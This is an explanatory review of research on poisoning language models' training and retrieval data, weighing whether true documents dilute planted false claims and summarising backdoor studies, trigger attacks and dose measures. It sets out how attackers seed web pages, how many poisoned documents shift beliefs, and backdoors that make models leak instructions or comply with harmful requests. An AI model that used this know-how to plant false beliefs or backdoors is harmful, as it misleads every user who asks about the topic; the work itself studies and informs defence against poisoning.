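# Poisoning the factual beliefs and preferences of language models when true information competes

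## What belief poisoning is and how its dose is measured

Data poisoning means placing false, slanted or otherwise harmful material in the data a machine learning system learns from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. A company that wants chatbots to favour its printers, or a campaigner who wants them to repeat a false claim about a vaccine, can publish suitable pages and wait for developers to collect them. Belief poisoning is the form of data poisoning in which an attacker plants documents to shift a model's answers on a topic for every user who asks about it.

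Nobody has settled how much text such an attack needs. In October 2025 researchers showed that about 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and that the number barely changed as the rest of the training data grew more than twentyfold. But nothing in the clean data contradicted that behaviour. Training data already contains many true pages about a vaccine, for example, and those pages may weaken the effect of a false claim about it on the model.

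### How a model learns from text

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. During training, a program feeds the model real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so a sentence that names Marseille as the capital of France raises the probability of "Marseille" in the same way that other sentences raise the probability of "Paris".

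Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of these stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest, running over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Shorter stages follow on selected material, including 100 billion tokens aimed at skills such as mathematics and code. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by teaching it to imitate example answers, to favour better answers over worse ones, and to earn rewards on tasks that a program can check. Post-training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

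That imbalance explains why research on poisoning by outsiders concentrates on pretraining. Companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out, but a pretraining corpus is too large to read. Outsiders can also poison continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model on new text with the same next-token objective, usually to update it or adapt it to a field such as law. The new corpus is much smaller than the original, so the same number of false pages makes up a larger share of it.

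### Belief as a preference between answers

A model's belief, in this literature, is a measurable tendency to prefer one of several competing answers to a question. The term implies nothing about inner conviction. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, give it a precise form. For a prompt x, a true answer y⁺ and a plausible false answer y⁻, they compute

Δ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

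where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer y after the prompt x. For an answer of several tokens, the log-probability is the sum over its tokens, each taken after the ones before it. A positive Δ means that the model prefers the true answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Marseille" 0.02; then Δ is about 3.4. If poisoning brings the two to 0.2 and 0.3, Δ falls to about −0.4 and the belief has flipped, even though "Paris" remains a quite likely output.

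The same comparison works where no answer is true. Zhang and colleagues test whether a model gives the sentence "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" a higher probability than the same sentence with the brands swapped. The preference score is the percentage of such questions on which the attacker's answer has the higher probability. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) averages over 20 prompts that the poisoned text did not contain, so 0% means the model always favours the rival and 100% means it always favours the attacker's choice. Because web text already leans towards one brand or another, an unpoisoned model may not score 50%. The informative figure is therefore the change in score from an otherwise identical clean model, which Zhang and colleagues report.

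These scores have some weaknesses. A preference score changes only when the model switches which brand it prefers, so a model that goes from strongly to slightly preferring Epson gets the same score. Summing log-probabilities also penalizes longer answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Swapping two brand names in an otherwise identical sentence largely avoids this problem, but comparing free-form answers does not. A model can also rank the false answer above the true one but give neither in its reply, so Churina and colleagues also sort the written replies into correct, poisoned and ambiguous.

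Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether "belief" is the right word. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested part of this question. They gave a range of models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. From some of a model's responses to a case, they inferred a numerical degree of belief and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Researchers mostly use small models in poisoning experiments because training from scratch is expensive. If poisoning shifts a small model's answers to one wording of a question, that is weaker evidence of a shift under other wordings than it would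 be in a leading model.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Most research on poisoning language models concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that stay hidden until a particular string, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested three backdoors alongside belief poisoning. When triggered, one made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. Their belief attack, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger. The poisoned documents were short dialogues in which a user compared two products or two facts and the assistant always favoured the attacker's choice, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas.

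A backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger string, so ordinary testing misses it. Belief poisoning has no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about the topic, including the developer's testers. The testers will notice only if they ask about that topic and know the right answer, and some questions, such as which of two printer brands uses ink more efficiently, may have no agreed answer.

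Whether an attack uses a trigger also affects how much clean text competes with the poison. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the network can learn it as a separate feature, a process that *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) models mathematically. Untriggered poison about Texas and California has to compete with plentiful clean text about both states. Even so, work on pretraining poisoning has mostly studied triggered attacks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used documents that state a false rule in ordinary prose, much as a belief attack would, but the rule concerned what to do when a trigger appears.

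### Text learned and text retrieved

A chatbot can also repeat a false claim that was not in its training data. Many systems use retrieval, which means that when a user asks a question, they search the web or a private collection and add a few of the pages they find to the model's prompt. A false page among them can change the answer without changing the model's parameters.

Poisoning a searchable collection can work with very few documents. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) added five documents written around the target query to two collections, where they made up 0.10 to 0.14% of the documents. A standard 0-to-1 score for ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.183 on one collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 on the other. The experiment measured only which documents the search returned, not the answers a model gave. A survey, *From AI-Generated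 Content to Agentic Action* (2026), cites PoisonedRAG, an attack on answers that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question.

Five documents per question resembles the finding about 250 training documents, but the mechanism is different. A search system ranks pages and passes only the top few to the model, so false pages that rank lower don't affect the answer, however many there are. In training, every document in the corpus adjusts the parameters. Deleting a page removes it from future searches, but a belief learned from it in training stays in the parameters until further training changes it.

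Marketers and propagandists can use both routes at once by seeding content, which means publishing pages, posts or reviews for models to learn from or retrieve. If a chatbot with web search recommends a seeded brand, the recommendation alone does not show which route produced it, so an experiment on beliefs has to switch retrieval off.

### Count, corpus share and topic share

Researchers measure the dose of poison in different ways, and much of the disagreement about how easy belief poisoning is stems from disagreement about which measure matters. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or tokens in the training data. The corpus share divides that number by the size of the whole corpus. The topic share divides it by the number of training documents that bear on the same question. These are the poisoned documents and the competing documents, which give the true answer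 or at least a different answer from the poison's. With m poisoned documents, t competing documents and N documents in the corpus, the corpus share is m/N and the topic share is m/(m + t).

Suppose an attacker adds 250 false documents about a rare disease to a corpus of one billion documents that already contains 100 true ones about the disease. In a second case, the attacker adds 250 false documents about a common disease, and the corpus already contains a million true ones about it.

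| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| True documents on the topic | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Poison count | 250 | 250 |
| Corpus share | 0.000025% | 0.000025% |
| Topic share | 71% | 0.025% |

Count and corpus share cannot distinguish the two attacks. Topic share differs by a factor of nearly 3,000.

Corpus growth also affects the measures differently. If the developer adds a billion documents of computer code, the corpus share halves and the topic share stays the same. If the developer instead collects twice as much of everything, including true pages about the diseases, both shares fall, with the topic share dropping to 56% for the rare disease and 0.0125% for the common one. These two ways of adding clean data have different consequences for an attacker, and an experiment that adds only unrelated text tests only the first.

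Published doses need to be converted before they can be compared. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. Graf and colleagues set their "token poison rate", the share of corpus tokens that are poisoned, to 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% for models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so at the lowest rate the smallest model was trained on roughly 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000, a twentyfold difference at the same rate. Churina and colleagues continued pretraining on a corpus made up solely of statements about the facts under test, and their poison ratio is the fraction of those statements that were false. The ratio is therefore a share of the new text about those facts, and it leaves out whatever the model had already learned about them in its original pretraining.

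Measuring the dose in documents is also different from measuring it in tokens. In its own account of the 250-document study, the AI company Anthropic notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer. It is doubtful that one very long page would be as effective as 250 ordinary ones, since the same study found signs that the poison needs to appear at many separate training steps.

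Topic share is the hardest of these quantities to establish, partly because there is no clear cutoff for which documents bear on a question. A glowing review of an HP printer that never mentions Epson surely has some bearing on which brand is better, but less than a direct comparison. A news report with a Paris dateline only faintly supports the claim that Paris is the capital of France. An attacker can count the pages he has written, but neither he nor an outside researcher can easily count the competing ones in a company's private corpus.

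### The near-constant-number result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of measure pressing. The study, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, fixed the number of poisoned documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. Since larger models train on more text, that assumption implies that attacking a large model would take an implausible amount of poison.

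The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which earlier research proposed as the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus. They ran every configuration three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

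Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train a model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and text was already visibly degraded at an increase of 50.

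With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The smallest model was affected least, with an increase of around 240 compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. If corpus share determined success, the largest model would have been affected least.

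Model size and corpus size rose together in that comparison, so larger models, which learn from fewer examples, may simply have made up for the dilution. The runs on half and double the standard amount of text kept model size fixed, and the gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in each. The clean text varied only fourfold in those runs, but further experiments covered a wider range. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned proportion from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

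They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes an assistant's behaviour. The backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and the researchers increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the results, in which the success rate is 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β) for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n. By that formula, an attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate in the hundredfold larger dataset. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data about as well.

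The make-up of the fine-tuning data matters for beliefs. Besides the poison, the data contained ordinary harmless instructions and harmful requests without the trigger, which were answered with refusals. Those refusals are the study's closest thing to competing evidence, since they show the opposite response to the same kind of request. Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, and enlarged the dataset only by adding harmless instructions. So the poison made up half of the examples involving harmful requests in every run, regardless of the dataset's size.

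In a further test that did use contrary examples, the researchers trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo that already had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%, although tens of thousands of unrelated clean examples had made little difference while the backdoor was forming. The comparison is only suggestive, because the contrary examples came after the poison instead of mixed in with it, and order affects these attacks. Still, it fits the idea that text on the same subject has more effect than text on other subjects.

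All the behaviours in the study had triggers. Souly and colleagues say they explored "a narrow subset of backdoors". Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes effects, and leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues mention belief manipulation in an appendix as another possible target but did not test it. Their pretraining runs from scratch used at most 40 tokens per parameter, while recent production models use hundreds to thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the same 420,000 tokens would make up about 0.000007%.

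Later writers have often dropped these limits. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* presents as a key finding that poisoning in general depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples and not on their rate. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as a reference point when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach, although their own models carry a poisoned preference and no trigger. The 250-document figure may hold for beliefs too, but the experiments behind it cannot establish that, because the competing evidence in them was either absent or in a fixed ratio to the poison.

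In the notation above, Souly and colleagues kept m constant, let N grow, and found that the attack hardly weakened. A test for beliefs has to keep m constant and let t grow, to see whether adding true documents on the topic weakens the attack. If the number of false documents alone decides the effect, 250 of them will shift a model's answer about the common disease as far as its answer about the rare one. If their share of the documents on the topic decides it, an attacker who faces ten times as many true documents needs ten times as many false ones for the same effect. Results between these two are also possible.

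## The argument that true documents dilute false ones

The argument for topic share starts from training, which pushes a model to give each continuation roughly the probability with which it follows similar text in the data. True and false documents about a disease give different answers to the same question in similar sentences, and each document adjusts the parameters by about the same amount. A developer who collects more of the web also collects more true pages about the disease, so a fixed number of false pages makes up a smaller share of the text on the question, and the model gives the false answer less often.

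The true answer wins only because more documents give it, and a popular falsehood would win in the same way.

### A simple formula

If the argument holds, the probability that a model gives the false answer is

P(false) = w_f n_f / (w_f n_f + w_t n_t)

n_f is the number of false documents on the topic and n_t is the number of true ones (m and t in the earlier notation). The weights w_f and w_t measure how far an average document of each kind shifts the answer. If the weights are equal, they cancel, and P(false) is the topic share. The table shows the results for 250 false documents.

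| True documents | P(false), equal weights | P(false), each false document weighing as much as ten true ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 50% | 91% |
| 25,000 | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If every document had equal weight, 250 false documents among 500,000 true ones would make about one answer in 2,000 false. To make one answer in ten false, an attacker would need about 55,600 false documents.

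The tenfold weight makes the attack much stronger but doesn't stop the dilution. For the log-probability gap Δ defined earlier, the formula gives

Δ = log(w_t / w_f) + log(n_t / n_f)

so every tenfold increase in true documents adds about 2.3 to Δ, whatever the weights. For 250 documents to keep their effect while n_t grows, the weight of a false document relative to a true one would have to grow at the same pace. A larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples may offset its larger corpus when nothing contradicts the poison. But such a model presumably learns faster from true documents too, in which case the ratio of the weights stays where it was.

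### Whether training reproduces frequencies

The usual training objective is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, where p is the probability that the model gave each one. Suppose that a fraction q of the sentences on some question end with the false answer and the rest with the true one. A model that gives the false answer probability p has an average loss of

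−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = q. Giving the rarer answer no probability at all would make the loss infinite. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of loss as a coverage metric, since a low value requires the model to cover as much of the reference distribution as possible.

Real models only approximate this minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to expect pretrained models to come close on average. If the total probability of all outputs that a model rates above some threshold differs from their total frequency in the data, scaling those probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment has not finished learning. Because the result concerns totals over many outputs, a model can satisfy it and still assign badly wrong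 probabilities to claims about one disease. The result also applies only to pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and they warn that post-training may break the match.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested frequency matching more directly. He trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how a model divided its probability between the correct solution and every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5%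 and 48.8% at four model sizes up to 86 million parameters. Most of the shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In a related experiment with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the figure stayed within one percentage point of 50%.

The result was different with random errors, against which the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution 59.0%. Krestnikov also trained models of that size on a slightly wider set of problems, with one, two or four random errors per correct solution. The correct solution got 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, while frequency matching would have given 50%, 33.3% and 20%. Dilution worked in the expected direction, but more weakly than the counts alone would imply. In the formula, a correct solution weighed about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3 times as much as a wrong one, so the weights changed with the mix.

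An attacker who repeats the same claim in 250 documents probably won't face this handicap, since his documents resemble the consistent false rule more than the random errors. But consistency doesn't always remove it. Krestnikov found that the correct solution still got 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter models against one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a calculation. Mathematics may also be a special case, because a model can learn to compute the right answer, which it can't do for a question like which of two printer brands uses less ink.

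### Answer rates and top-ranked answers

Even if a model matches frequencies perfectly, two reasonable tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attack. If the test samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the rate of false answers equals P(false) and changes smoothly with the mix of documents. If it always takes the top-ranked answer, the answer changes from true to false only when the total weight of the false documents passes that of the true ones.

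Suppose weights are equal and an attacker raises his topic share from 1% to 45%. Sampled false answers become 45 times as common, but the top-ranked answer stays true. If he then raises his share to 55%, the sampled rate rises by ten percentage points and the top-ranked answer becomes false. Researchers will therefore report a gradual effect of share if they sample answers, and a threshold if they look at top-ranked answers.

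Preference scores fall between the two because they cover many questions or wordings, and the model's preference flips at different points for different ones. In Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule, the models ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the examples, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. If every pair had flipped at the same point, both figures would have been 100%.

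Rankings also depend on how many different false answers the documents give. If 40% of the documents give the true date of an event and the rest divide evenly among three false dates, the true date ranks first with 40% against 20% for each false one, although most sampled answers will be false. This explains much of the gap between two of Krestnikov's results. His 86-million-parameter models ranked the correct solution above the random error in the training data in 87.4% of pairs, yet the correct solutions received only 59.0% of the probability. An attacker who wants to change the top-ranked answer therefore does better to repeat one false answer than to use several. A tester who compares the true answer with a single false alternative may miss much of the effect of an attack that uses several.

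Chatbots' sampled answers also don't necessarily match the frequencies they learned. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models were instructed to choose between two actions at stated odds. When answering immediately, most of them, including frontier models, chose the likelier action nearly every time, and one did so in all 23,040 of its answers. Following odds in a game isn't the same as recalling a fact. But if post-training sharpens learned probabilities about facts in a similar way, a chatbot would almost never repeat a false claim found in a small share of the relevant documents, and would almost always repeat one found in most of them.

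Log-probabilities and answers can also diverge as a model learns new facts, so whether an old claim appears to have survived can depend on which is measured. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained facts into a model one after another. Some facts learned from repeated statements no longer appeared in the model's answers to any test question, yet the sentences stating them kept about 69% of their log-probability gain from training. Most answers to those questions gave the newest fact instead.

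### Features that keep documents apart

The formula assumes that true and false documents answer the question in the same contexts. A unique trigger breaks that assumption. When a prompt contains the trigger, only documents that also contain it share the prompt's context, so n_t is close to zero and the formula gives the planted behaviour a probability near 100%, however large the corpus. Souly and colleagues used backdoors of this kind.

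Less artificial features can separate true documents from false ones too. A false claim may appear only in forum posts, or only in user-assistant dialogues like those Zhang and colleagues planted. A model can learn to associate one answer with forum posts and another with encyclopedias. Then adding encyclopedia articles would do little to dilute the false answer when a prompt reads like a forum post, and the forum posts would cause little harm on other prompts.

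Clean examples can even strengthen the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the open model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of the lists, none of which contained a word of German, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names or no name. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

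Number lists can carry a trait in this way only when the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same parameters. But Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment without that requirement. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete nineteenth-century name. They then asked it general questions that mentioned Michael, and 8.1% of its replies had a nineteenth-century character. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use raised that share to 71.9%.

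Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so those examples can't show which of the two goes with the trait. Clean examples contain the same task without the name or the trait, so the model ties the trait to the name. When they removed the name from the poisoned examples in the German experiment, the effect disappeared.

These experiments concern personas and habits learned in fine-tuning, and factual claims in pretraining may behave differently. If the mechanism carries over, true documents will confine a false claim to prompts that share some feature with the false documents, but won't remove it from those prompts. An attacker who wants to reach every user would then have to use the same formats and kinds of site as people who tell the truth, and dilution should work best under those conditions.

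### Where a topic ends

Anyone who applies the formula has to decide which documents to count. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 pages claiming that Renault's vans last longer than Citroën's. The corpus already contains 50,000 pages that mention Citroën. Of these, 2,000 compare it with Renault, and 300 of those discuss how long the vans last. The attacker's topic share is 0.5%, 11% or 45%, depending on which group counts as competing evidence. With equal weights, the formula predicts anything from a negligible effect to nearly even odds. A researcher who chooses the group after seeing the result could make the formula fit almost any outcome.

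Some evidence supports a narrow definition of which true documents compete with a false one. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained models of up to a billion parameters on it. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a factual question was a better predictor of whether a model would answer correctly than the number that mention either one, or the popularity of the subject's page. For the capital of France, this favours counting passages that mention both France and Paris over counting everything about France. But the number of joint mentions is an imperfect measure of competing evidence, since a page that denies a claim may mention the same two things as a page that asserts it.

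Even with a clear definition, the relevant passages are hard to count. A search for "Buffalo, New York" misses passages that call it "the Queen City" or just "the city", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns the football team and the animal. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for entities by name and alias, ignoring capital letters, the proportion of relevant results fell as low as 27%, whereas it stayed above 97% with their labels. The wording of a passage may also affect how much a model learns from it. Among facts that appeared often, the ones the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both entities outright instead of using a pronoun or a nickname.

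Studies of retrieval also have to choose which documents to count when calculating the share that is poisoned. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports an experiment that added two to seven one-sided documents on each of 42 controversial topics to a searchable collection. Its poisoning share for each topic counts only that topic's documents from a set labelled ProCon, which excludes neutral Wikipedia articles. That is reasonable for a search engine that passes a few relevant pages to a model. It is less clearly right for training, because a neutral article about vans may contain facts that bear on which ones last longer.

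One could replace the boundary with a weight for each document, from zero for a page on gardening to a high value for a direct comparison. That would be more accurate, but it would require measuring each page's influence. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by writing both the true and the false documents themselves, but their data will then be less like the web.

Whether true documents grow with the corpus also depends on which documents are counted. Another billion web pages will surely include more pages that mention Citroën, but they may include few new comparisons of how long its vans last. If most of those comparisons are copies, the developer may remove them as duplicates. A product launched last month has few true pages about it. The number of false pages may also grow, because other sites can copy an attacker's claim and a larger corpus would include those copies too.

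### Minimum exposure

With no true documents on a topic, the formula gives the false answer a probability of 100% after a single false document. That can't be right, since even 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor of Souly and colleagues. There may not be a sharp point at which a model has learned a fact, and *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) accordingly treats recall as a function of the number of times the model has encountered it. A simple repair to the formula is to add a constant b:

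P(false) = w_f n_f / (b + w_f n_f + w_t n_t)

The constant stands for whatever the model would say about the topic without any documents on it, such as guesses based on similar subjects. Suppose the constant, b, is 100 and both weights are 1. With no true documents, 25 false ones give a probability of 20% and 250 give 71%. With 25,000 true documents, 250 false ones give 0.99% with or without the constant. Under this formula, the outcome depends on the number of false documents when a topic is obscure, and on their share of the topic's documents when it is well documented.

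Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive an expression of the same form for a much simpler learner. In their model, a type of linear regression, each training sample provides information about one coordinate. The estimate for a coordinate is the sum of what its clean and poisoned samples contribute, divided by their total weight plus a penalty. The penalty keeps the estimate near zero when samples are few, but as their number grows the estimate approaches a weighted average of the clean and poisoned data. They use the model to study how poison degrades general performance on clean text, so it supports the repaired formula only by analogy.

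Other experiments suggest that b grows with the amount of unrelated text instead of staying constant. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training data, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped, and with the biographies at 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each had appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, also failed to learn them at 20% after each had appeared about 200 times.

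Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its loss most by storing patterns that occur often. Below a certain frequency, storing a fact reduces the loss less than storing something else would. Unrelated text can therefore crowd out a claim without contradicting it. *Hubble* (2025) reports a similar effect in models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised inserted passages better when the corpus was smaller, even when the passages appeared the same number of times.

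These findings are hard to reconcile with the near-constant number, because they imply that corpus share matters even when nothing competes with the poison. The amount the models had to learn may explain part of the difference. The 320,000 biographies contained 1.6 million separate details, while all 250 poisoned documents in the backdoor study taught one behaviour. Gu and colleagues found that models memorised more biographies when only a random subset was kept, so that each remaining one appeared more often. They also found that the critical share falls as models grow. An attacker who repeats one claim in a large model's training data is therefore much better placed than their experiments with small models might suggest. But the claim must still appear often enough for the model to learn it, and it isn't known how that minimum depends on corpus size for plain factual claims.

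### An ordinary name as a trigger

The attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is a hard case for the dilution argument. It targeted names and phrases that already had a familiar meaning, such as "James Bond". Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks with written instructions. Wan and colleagues used about 500 training examples from each of ten tasks, which involved judging whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. They inserted between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of these tasks, mostly negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labelled as positive. They then put the name into negative texts from 13 other tasks. When 100 of the training examples were poisoned, a model with 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of those texts as positive.

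The name "James Bond" worked like a trigger, but ordinary users also type it. The attack also taught the models to treat the phrase "this talentless actor" as a sign of a positive text. Wan and colleagues conclude that 100 examples can overwrite an "immense pre-training prior". The formula would predict almost no effect if every pretraining document that mentioned James Bond counted as competing evidence with equal weight.

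A defender of the dilution argument can reply that most of those documents didn't compete. An article about a Bond film doesn't show how to label a review, and few of the roughly 5,000 clean fine-tuning examples are likely to have mentioned Bond. So n_t may have been small after all, as it is for an invented trigger. This reply is weaker for "this talentless actor", because ordinary negative reviews use words like "talentless" in their usual sense. There it seems more likely that the late, task-specific examples weighed far more than pretraining text, contrary to the assumption of equal weights.

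Other results from the same experiments show that the number and share of poisoned examples do not by themselves determine how often an attack succeeds. The attack on the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 21.4% of texts after two passes through the training data and on 92.8% after all ten, with the same examples in the same proportions.

The variety of tasks containing poisoned examples also mattered. In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make models produce useless output on any task that mentioned the name, and spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of training tasks. When the examples were confined to two tasks, scores on other tasks fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. The drop grew to between 43 and 46 points when the examples were spread over 36 tasks.

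Wan and colleagues also tried poisoning with correctly labelled examples, so checking each example for accuracy would not have stopped the attack. They chose positive texts that mentioned James Bond repeatedly and that a model tended to misread as negative. One hundred of these led to errors on 55.6% of the test texts, and 400 led to errors on 77.6%.

None of this shows whether clean examples about James Bond would have diluted the poison. Wan and colleagues changed the number of poisoned examples but not the clean data, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. Souly and colleagues make the same point about earlier work on fine-tuning attacks in general. To separate the two effects, someone would have to keep the 100 poisoned examples fixed and add increasing numbers of correctly labelled negative reviews that mention James Bond.

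## Why some documents weigh more than others

The dilution formula weights true and false documents separately, so an attacker who can raise the weight of his documents needs fewer of them. Several research groups have trained models on contradictory text to find out which version the models learn. The number of documents on each side mattered a great deal, but so did how well the false documents agreed with one another, how they were written, and how reliable their source had been on other subjects.

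### Scattered and consistent errors

Suppose half of the documents on a question give the true answer, and the other half are split evenly among N false answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.5/N, which is 0.05 if there are ten. If a tester compares the true answer with any single false one, the true answer will be more probable whenever N is at least two. This happens because each false answer is rarer in the documents, even though the model has no preference for the truth.

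Krestnikov argues that this flaw affects research on contradictory training data generally, because researchers usually rely on such pairwise tests. His own measure avoids it by setting the correct solution against all the possible wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(false_N))

The two measures diverged sharply in an experiment that trained models with 3.5 million parameters on data where about half the solutions were wrong. Each wrong solution followed a false rule drawn at random from a set of N. A model that copied the frequencies in this data would be right about 50% of the time for any N.

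| Number of false rules | Pairs in which the correct solution ranked higher | Correct solution's share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Between one false rule and two, the pairwise score jumps by 32 points but the share barely moves, so the pairs alone are weak evidence that the models favour the truth more strongly as false rules multiply. The later fall in the share is partly an artefact, because small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. In an earlier version of his paper, Krestnikov used the jump as his main evidence for an explanation of why models prefer the truth, but he has since withdrawn it as evidence.

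Splitting can't explain the 59.0% share that correct solutions received against random errors in Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models. He first attributed this advantage to compression. A few rules cover all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so correct solutions take up less of its capacity. If that were the reason, their share should rise when the competing false rules take more capacity to store. He tested false rules containing 1, 4, 16 and 64 arbitrary constants, and instead of rising, the share went from 55.6% to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. He now treats compression as the motivation for the work and no longer as an established mechanism.

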